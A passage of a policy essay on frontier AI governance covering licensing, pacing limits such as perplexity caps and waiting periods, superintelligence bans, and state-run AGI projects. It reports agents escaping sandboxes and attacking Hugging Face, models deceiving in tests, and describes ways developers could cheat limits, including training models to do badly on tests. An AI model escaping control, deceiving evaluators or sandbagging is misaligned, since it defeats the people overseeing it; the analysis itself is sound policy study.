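Lost innovation is a more serious drawback. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A standard FDA review takes about ten months, and a review of that length would have kept GPT-6 Astra off the market until July 2027. Hospitals and power companies would have to wait for better tools to defend their networks. If the license covered only release, the developer could keep using the model internally during the review. Because the length of tasks that models can handle is doubling every four months, the public would have models that could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as those the developer's internal models could handle. That gap would work against one purpose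 of the law, which is to prevent concentrations of power.

A short deadline for each decision would limit this damage. Approving the company instead of every model would also limit it, much as governments license banks without approving each loan. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier rules should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. The July FRONTIER text comes close to this, since its verifiers mainly judge how a company manages risk. But a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, so the state would also need an emergency power.

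Opponents can also reasonably doubt that officials have the skill to evaluate models. Placing ten evaluators at each of six companies would cost $24 million a year, assuming $400,000 per evaluator with overheads, which is more than twice CAISI's entire budget of $10 million. Congress could fund the work by charging developers fees, as the FDA charges drug companies. Relying on private verifiers wouldn't end the shortage of experts, because the verifiers would need them too. Under the July text, the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after officials license the first verifier able to take a client, so it would never begin if none qualified.

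The objection that nobody can yet write the standard is the hardest to answer. The July text would have verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and size. In numbers, a model passes if:

B > p × L

Suppose that the benefits (B) are worth $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost (L) $1 trillion. The model then passes if the probability of catastrophe (p) is below 10%, a threshold that hardly any voter would accept. Estimates of p could also easily differ by a factor of ten. And the formula compares releasing the model with never releasing it, when the choice is often between releasing it now and releasing it in three months with better safeguards. Waiting would sacrifice only three months of benefits.

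Officials can still write narrower standards, such as requiring a developer to protect its weights against a specified kind of attacker, monitor its agents constantly, and show that its safeguards survive a fixed number of hours of expert attack. Meeting these standards doesn't prove that a model is safe, but they give companies a definite requirement to meet and courts something to review. They would also have exposed the weak test environment that California alleges OpenAI used.

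Finally, an American license doesn't stop someone from downloading a capable Chinese model. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, so blocking an American model may delay access to its capabilities by only that long. If an equally capable model is free to download, a long ban would mostly burden the people who obey it, so the secretary should have to reconsider a block whenever a comparable open model appears. This argument is weaker for blocks on internal use, because an American company's escaped agents would be no less dangerous if a comparable foreign model existed.

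### The position in Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Bills that the outgoing Congress hasn't passed will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The sponsors will need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

Few Republicans have backed these bills so far. Maloy, from Utah, is the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, which is still the only bipartisan bill of the three. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, is talking to Trahan but hasn't joined her revised version. Hawley is a possible ally. He pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on an AI bill with Blumenthal, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

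President Trump is the larger obstacle. His June order ruled out a licensing requirement, but his administration has since held back models case by case. He may not want to give up this discretion for a law that requires officials to explain their decisions. He could change his mind after another serious incident, or accept a weaker bill to avoid a stronger one.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state AI rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill limited the override to three functions, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. None of the December bills overrides stronger state laws. Some conservatives had also opposed preemption, including the Texas Republican Chip Roy, who called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing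 the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Leading developers have proposed federal rules of their own. Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October. The bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would also override some state laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the bill would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today.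 Anthropic then promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The criticism was fair, although the July FRONTIER text uses the same casualty and damage figures as the draft. FRONTIER covers more kinds of harm, including chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. A threshold this high is questionable in either bill. The Hugging Face agents did far less than $1 billion of damage, so to meet the threshold the government would have had to argue that something much worse was about to happen.

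The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint that a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, published in June. The blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Cause went much further in a September letter published by ARI (2026), asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies.

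Public opinion favors the coalition. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But "guardrails" can mean anything from a published safety plan to a license. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed and that the laws that passed mostly copied what companies already did. If Congress behaves the same way, independent verification with an emergency power to block a model has a better chance of passing than a full licensing requirement.

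## Limits on the pace of development and bans on superintelligence

Officials who license or block models judge them one at a time, and they can fall behind if better models arrive every few weeks. Some proposals therefore restrict development itself. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities, or the inputs to them, may grow. A ban would forbid certain systems.

### From the 2023 pause letter to pacing

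In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company that July. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government ordered one.

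In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time, since Britain and the United States did not announce their testing institutes until November 2023.

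In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research but does not yet call for a slowdown.

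In September, Amodei called for companies to slow AI development enough for safety work and outside evaluators to keep up. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown him how a group of models could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under his proposal, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits. He says these agreements would sometimes need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors.

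### What a government could limit

| Limit | How to measure it | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count the operations in each training run | Use more efficient methods |
| Chips | Count them, and record what they are used for | Rent chips abroad, or label research as customer service |
| Automated research | Record how much research agents do and what people review | Have staff approve work they haven't really checked |
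| Growth in capability | Compare test scores over time | Train models to do badly on the tests |
| Text prediction | Measure the loss after pretraining | Make the loss look worse than it is |

A limit on training compute would slow progress but not stop it. More compute gives roughly a fivefold gain a year and better methods a sixfold one, or about thirtyfold together. If a government froze compute, better methods would still give sixfold growth a year, or perhaps somewhat less, because developers also need compute to test new methods. A limit at 10^26 operations would not have covered most of this year's Claude models, many of which were far below it, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

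Inspectors can count a company's chips, but the count doesn't show how much computing goes to AI development, because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute, how much AI research AI systems perform, and how well people oversee AI agents. These figures would be useful, but human approval can involve very little oversight, since an employee who approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day averages less than a minute on each.

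### Bounds on growth in the SAFE AI Act

The draft SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. For example, it might insist that people choose the research questions and approve each large training run. But the bill doesn't require CAISI to use these powers, so a reluctant administration could leave them unused.

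A limit on how fast AI capabilities grow needs a scale to measure them, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that there is no good one. Ten points on a benchmark can be a small improvement in one place and a large one in another, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. METR's time horizons have a natural unit, hours, but the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, a model would need more than 14 months to go from the bottom of that range to the top. A company could therefore break a limit of one doubling a year and nobody could prove it, and Kinniment and colleagues expect measurement to get harder. CAISI would do better to start with limits on inputs and rules on oversight.

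### OpenAI's proposal to limit text prediction

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure in late November. Perplexity is a simple function of the pretraining loss L:

perplexity = e^L

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model and proposed common limits on these scores. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Unlike a compute limit, a limit on these scores takes account of more efficient pretraining.

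Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with developers demonstrating adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where this threshold should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026) says in *People must remain in control of the future* that this amounts to having no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far. OpenAI has at least given competitors some useful information. By its own account, it also paused work on its strongest models in September, when an agent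 got out of a sandbox.

The main problem with perplexity is that it can miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning, so a limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of it.

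凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes Kaplan's reply for Anthropic on 4 December, which raised the same objection and two others. One is that developers could make the loss look worse with almost no harm to the model. The other is that if governments limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

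*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of cheating on a perplexity limit. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains the letter. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

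Larsen and colleagues also worry about an "overhang", in which a company saves up improved training methods that the limit stops it from using. Progress could then jump when the limit ends or when a spy steals the methods. They would still support the limit, because the delay gives safety researchers time and officials can improve a flawed standard later. They would prefer to limit research on new training methods as well.

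Besides the loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are better, but outsiders would struggle to check them, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Any limit would also have to cover unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three such Anthropic models from August to November, and the newest scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

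### Anthropic's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a more direct "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has promised only 14 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Amodei has said the wait could get longer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

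A waiting period costs less time than it appears to, because the company's older models can keep working. Suppose research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one. A wait of w days then delays the research by:

w × (1 − 1/r) days

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays research by less than 5 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 30. If the model makes research ten times as fast, the same waits delay it by about 13 and 81 days. The rule therefore has the most effect in a rapid takeoff, when a delay is most valuable, though 13 days is still very little time to find out whether a model is safe.

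In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. In his example, extremely dangerous AI is six model generations away, so waiting 14 days for each generation would delay it by at most 84 days.

Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and more than 100 employees are moving to safety work (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). At the recent pace measured by METR, the length of tasks that models can finish grows by about 27% in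 six weeks, so the delay gives competitors a real but modest opportunity. Investors weren't alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

### The American and British bills to ban superintelligence

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, almost three weeks after announcing it. It would make it illegal to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the bill defines loosely enough that it might cover some current models. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the bill would also:

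- Pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules for reviewing models.
- Create that agency at cabinet level. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their development, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- Punish people who violate or evade the rules with up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution.
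- Commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through agreements, work with allies and export controls.

The ban has no stated end, but the pause would end when the agency was ready, which gives companies a reason to want a working agency. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If a president refused to staff the agency, advanced development would stay paused. Under the July FRONTIER text, the same refusal would have left developers without a verifier and free to carry on.

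The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people or to modify its own functions. Banning these precursors makes sense, because it might be too late to act by the time anyone could confirm that a system was superintelligent. But models have already deceived people in laboratory tests, so the drafters would need to say how much deception would trigger the ban.

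British lawmakers have a bill with the same aim, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. An American ban would bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, while a British one would mainly affect Google DeepMind. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent company could train its models elsewhere. A British ban might therefore do more to set an example for other countries than to limit development. In practice, a bill needs at least the British government's tolerance to get through Parliament.

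### The argument for a ban

The case for a ban can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people.
2. If such a system escaped control, the harm could be worldwide and permanent.
3. Competition keeps developers from holding back voluntarily.
4. Governments should forbid an activity that could do such harm until someone can show how to control it.
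5. Therefore, governments should forbid superintelligence until someone can show how to control it.

The evidence for the first premise is good. OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times, and those agents were much weaker than a superintelligence would be. Kaplan cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason to avoid self-improvement without human oversight. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise, but his belief depends on methods that developers have yet to finish. The premise justifies a ban that lasts until those methods exist. Justifying a permanent ban would require evidence that the methods will never exist, and there is very little evidence either way.

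No one can test the second premise directly. Engineers could repair the damage at Hugging Face, and the world could eventually recover even from the botnet that Amodei describes. Permanent harm would require a system that could defeat every later attempt to shut it down. Uuk and colleagues found only weak evidence for the abilities this would take. But the premise says only that the harm could be permanent, and a fairly small chance of that may be enough to justify waiting. Delaying superintelligence by T years is worthwhile if:

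(p₁ − p₂) × L > T × b

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of catastrophe without and with the delay, L is the loss from a catastrophe, and b is the benefit that people miss each year. If L equals 100 years of benefits, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, in which case the delay would easily be worthwhile. A permanent ban is much harder to justify with this formula, because the missed benefits keep adding up.

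The third premise is too strong as written. OpenAI paused some training in September, which it says came "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic has delayed its next model. These examples show that a company can hold back for a few weeks, but not that it would hold back for a year while its competitors went ahead. *Pacing the Frontier* makes the same point about companies and countries, and the people who signed it have experienced competitive pressure firsthand.

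The fourth premise is a value judgment, and it is less strict than it sounds. Developers learn how to control AI partly by building it, so banning all dangerous models until researchers know how to control them might prevent researchers from finding out. But a ban on superintelligence need not stop research on existing models, which Amodei calls an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Whether it did would depend on how lawmakers defined superintelligence. On balance, the argument supports a binding limit that governments can lift, but not a permanent one.

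### Replies to the ban

The most common objection to slowing or stopping development is that rivals would continue. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Amodei also cites the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first as a reason not to stop. How strong this objection is depends on how long the pause lasts. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, and the gap has since narrowed. A wait of 60 to 90 days would probably fit within an American lead of that size, but an indefinite pause would not. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

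Supporters of a ban can answer that a country gains nothing by being first to build something it can't control. That argument would persuade a rival government only if it also doubted it could control the technology. A national ban therefore works much better as part of an agreement with China, and Sanders has urged Trump to seek one with President Xi Jinping. Casar says some in the tech industry have objected to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement.

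A ban would also delay benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. Specialized programs for drug design could continue, but researchers increasingly rely on general models, which the bill would hold at their present level during the pause.

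Critics can also say that nobody can draw the line between superintelligence and ordinary AI. The bill's wording can fairly be criticized, but the objection is a weaker argument against a ban than it seems, because speed limits are somewhat arbitrary too. Legislators could set the line well below the point of danger, although this would forbid some harmless systems.

Enforcement is the most serious difficulty. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $114 million today, and only a few companies could pay for one. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, the same ability will cost about $530,000 in three years and $15,000 in five. Those figures are probably too low, since many improvements work less well in small runs and a superintelligence would presumably need more compute than today's models, but costs will still fall. As they do, a ban that starts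 with inspections of a few dozen data centers could end with officials monitoring every university computing cluster and reading private researchers' code. Governments could delay this by limiting the publication of new training methods, but that would also be intrusive.

This is another reason to treat a ban as temporary. A ban can delay superintelligence for years while training is expensive and easy to detect, and officials should use that time to develop control methods and defenses that will still work once training is cheaper and harder to detect.

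### Who supports what

| Person or group | Position |
|---|---|
| 1,171 employees of frontier companies | Government should help develop the tools for a slowdown |
| Altman and Brockman (OpenAI) | Shared limits, with perplexity as a measure |
| Kaplan (Anthropic) | Limits that combine pretraining loss with other measures |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Waiting periods and evaluators by law, but no pause |
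| Larsen and colleagues (AI Futures Project) | A perplexity limit now, with limits on new training methods |
| Häggström | Stop, because slowing down isn't enough |
| Sanders and Casar | A pause now and a ban on superintelligence |

Industry leaders signed the employees' statement too, including Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race. Other skeptics doubt the danger. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train" about self-improvement. A government can meet Karpf's objection by setting the limits itself, but Riedl's doubt is harder to settle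 while the companies hold most of the evidence.

The public is more willing than most of the industry to slow AI development, but support varies with a poll's wording. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51% of about 2,400 American adults supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it. YouGov's polls that month used other wordings and found 58–61% in favor. In a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure includes people who would accept superintelligence once it is proven safe, so it doesn't measure support for a permanent ban. In their newsletter, Transformer, Hashim and colleagues describe a more recent poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

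## AGI projects run or controlled by the state

Licenses, speed limits and bans all leave AI development in private hands. A government could instead build AGI itself, or take charge of the companies that are trying to. Officials would decide directly when to train a model and when to stop. They would no longer depend on companies for information, but they would be checking their own work.

### Degrees of control

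| Form | What the government controls | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement and shared computing | What it buys, and who uses its own machines | The Lux supercomputer at Oak Ridge |
| Public-private partnership | The goals of joint projects | The Genesis Mission |
| Emergency powers | Which orders companies fill first, and who gets scarce chips | The Defense Production Act |
| Single national project | All frontier training in the country | A program proposed to Congress in 2024 |
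| Ownership | The company itself, if the stake is large enough | Talks about a 5% stake in OpenAI |

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets a US president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense, and lets the president control who receives essential supplies. A president who reserved the country's advanced chips for one project would in effect stop everyone else from training frontier models, without nationalizing any company. Whether the act allows this is disputed, especially without the agreement of Congress and the courts. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills on his own authority during the Korean War.

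Full ownership would give the government the most control, but a small stake gives it very little. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund", to which OpenAI would donate shares, and says that Senator Sanders wanted to go further. By July OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report cited in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). PYMNTS reported that month that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

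At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $70 billion, or about $200 for every American. Government ownership of that stake might be a sensible way to share the wealth, but an owner of 5% can't stop a dangerous model. The stake also gives the government a reason not to try, because it would lose $7 billion if blocking a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth. This conflict of interest is a better objection than the main one in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), which is that Republicans who called Democrats socialists now favor state ownership.

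### The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

The best-known proposal for a national project comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted for, is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. The defense secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX rating", which makes suppliers fill those orders before all others.

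The companies would therefore still do much of the work, but their goal is less clear. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second. The second part is close to superintelligence, so Congress would be funding a race toward something that Sanders and Casar want to criminalize.

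Two years later, Congress has not created the program.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but never mentions AGI. It directs the Energy Department to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train specialized models on the data, and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). That would require growth of about 7% a year, though there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity.

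The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions after the first year, along with the Lux supercomputer. One project aims to simulate up to a billion electric-grid scenarios in 24 hours. These figures mostly describe activity and goals, so it is too early to tell whether science has sped up.

Public funding for the Genesis Mission is modest. A competition in March offered $293 million, and *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports $159 million in second-phase awards in October. When Trump signed the order, Scientific American noted that it set no budget and came amid massive cuts to research funding. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to it.

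Companies have contributed far more, although in kind. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). In November the department put the total at $2.5 billion, more than eight times the value of the March competition. Genesis gives officials a say in which scientific problems researchers work on, but no control over how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its next model.

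### Public laboratories like CERN

People who want a public project without a military race usually cite CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 to share equipment that none of them could easily afford alone. Its founding agreement rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory set up the same way could let university researchers study large models without asking a company for access.

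A "CERN for AI" would have to keep its most capable models secret, or else confine itself to safety research and weaker models, because publishing the weights of a model good at hacking, unlike publishing a measurement of a particle, would give people a weapon. At the prices assumed earlier, a budget like CERN's, which is more than $1 billion a year, would pay for only about ten training runs of 10^26 operations, with little left for staff or failed experiments.

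In February 2025, the European Commission compared its planned AI "gigafactories", large computing centers built with private partners, to CERN. Genesis, with its hundreds of institutions and shared machines, also resembles CERN more than the Manhattan Project. None of the leading models of late 2026 comes from a public laboratory.

### How to make a national project safer

Hastings-Woodhouse asks what should happen if the US government does bring AGI development under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should. She announces four priorities but sets out only three:

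- Find out how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make very capable AI behave as intended. Otherwise the project might learn that it can't control its system only after building it.
- Keep the option of giving up the race. If nobody can build AGI safely in time, beating China to it would not help.
- Plan for success. Leaders need to know beforehand how they would use a decisive advantage without violence, and without frightening other countries into attacking.

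Her seven safety features are more concrete.

| Feature | How it would work | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous abilities through urgent and protected channels | Leaders hearing about a danger too late |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run | Work continuing past a warning sign |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve large training runs and internal uses | Leaders approving their own risks |
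| Audit and risk monitoring | One team tests the safeguards and another estimates the risk | Safeguards that only look effective, and wishful estimates |
| Geopolitics division | Separate staff track rivals and plan for crises | Racing against an imaginary competitor |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check limits on AI | Agreements failing because nobody can check them |
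| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do, and how fast | Research outrunning human review |

Staff would report about once a quarter, whenever a listed ability appeared, and whenever "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. OpenAI's framework used a factor of two and Google DeepMind's a factor of six. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, as estimated earlier, a factor of two would trigger about five reports a year and a factor of six about two.

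Suppose an engineer sees a model trying to break out of its training environment. She tells a designated colleague, who stops the run. He has no contact with the model while on duty, so it can't persuade him not to. Within an hour she explains her reasons to the auditors and risk monitors, and if they take the threat seriously, the case reaches the board a few hours later. Toyota lets assembly workers stop the production line in much the same way. A saboteur could abuse this power, but only briefly, because a longer halt needs senior approval.

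The board matters most. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for it is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has at most five members, all subject to Senate confirmation and no more than three from one party. The Energy Department can reject that board's advice, so she wants Congress to make the AGI board's decisions binding. A supermajority would have to approve each major step, such as starting a large training run or letting staff use the new model. If that means two thirds, a five-member board with the same party limit would need four votes, so one party couldn't approve a risky step alone.

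A president could still try to replace the members. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. In June 2025 he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse also uses as a model.

The features also conflict with the usual reason for having a project, which is to reach AGI quickly. Before each step, staff would have to present evidence that it was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet do this for much more advanced models, so following her rules would delay AGI. The delay is reasonable for the sake of safety, but a Congress that had funded "racing" would probably be reluctant to accept it.

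### Security, racing and democratic control

The strongest argument for a national project is theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help. Having fewer targets could help as well. Suppose that spies have a 10% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one of five companies, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that they succeed at least once is:

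1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

With a single project and the same security, the chance of a theft is 10%. Spies would all aim at one target, but a theft would remain less likely than with several projects as long as their chance of success stayed below 41%. Still, governments could help companies without controlling them, by vetting staff, warning companies about spies and paying for secure data centers under ordinary contracts.

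A single project would also end the race between American companies. It could adopt one set of rules for pausing without the risk that a less careful competitor would overtake it. But merging the companies could speed up AI. If five equal companies pooled their chips, the largest training run could use five times as much compute, which is about a year's growth at the recent pace. The project would have to limit its training runs just to keep AI from advancing faster than before.

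In October 2026 Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that society can't leave a "weapon of mass destruction" in the hands of oligarchs. Voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI. But most of a national AGI project would be secret, so voters could judge little of it. Democratic control would depend on Congress, through the budget and the board.

The libertarian-leaning R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, by Adam Thierer, observes that every revolution in communications technology has led to calls for political control, always for reasons such as safety and jobs. This is a fair warning, because those reasons could be given for controlling almost any invention. But they may still be good reasons to control a particular technology, such as AI. Few Americans, for example, would want private companies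 to own nuclear weapons.

A state-run project could easily lose experts. Researchers who dislike secret or military work could resign, and those born abroad might not get security clearances. The US government's record with its own AI testers isn't encouraging either, since it fired one director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within days. A project that contracted with AI companies would keep more of their staff than one that took the companies over.

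China would probably see a declared national project as more threatening than several competing companies, and might speed up its own work or try sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare for threats up to and including nuclear strikes.

### Power in the hands of the executive

The most serious objection is that AGI could let a government act without its people's cooperation. A president who wants to do something illegal depends on soldiers, police officers and tax officials, some of whom will refuse or tell a reporter. AI systems trained to obey could do the same work without refusing. They could also read everybody's messages, which no secret police force has ever had the staff to do. And a state that earned most of its income from AI would have less reason to care what taxpayers thought.

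Today's agents are too unreliable to run a ministry, but a project that succeeded would by definition remove that obstacle.

Companies could abuse AGI too, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a handful of them already hold this kind of power. But a government can prosecute a company, while it is much harder for anyone to prosecute a secret project under the president. She wants plans for responding to an "internal coup" by people inside the project, perhaps with an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Neither would help much if the president, who commands the military, led the coup. She leaves the wider problem of concentrated power out of her paper, and this is the paper's largest gap.

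Congress could reduce the danger by requiring approval from more than one branch of government before anyone changes whose instructions the system follows, having independent experts test models for hidden loyalties, and giving itself and the courts access to systems as capable as the president's. The simplest protection is to keep several developers under separate control, which a single national project rules out.

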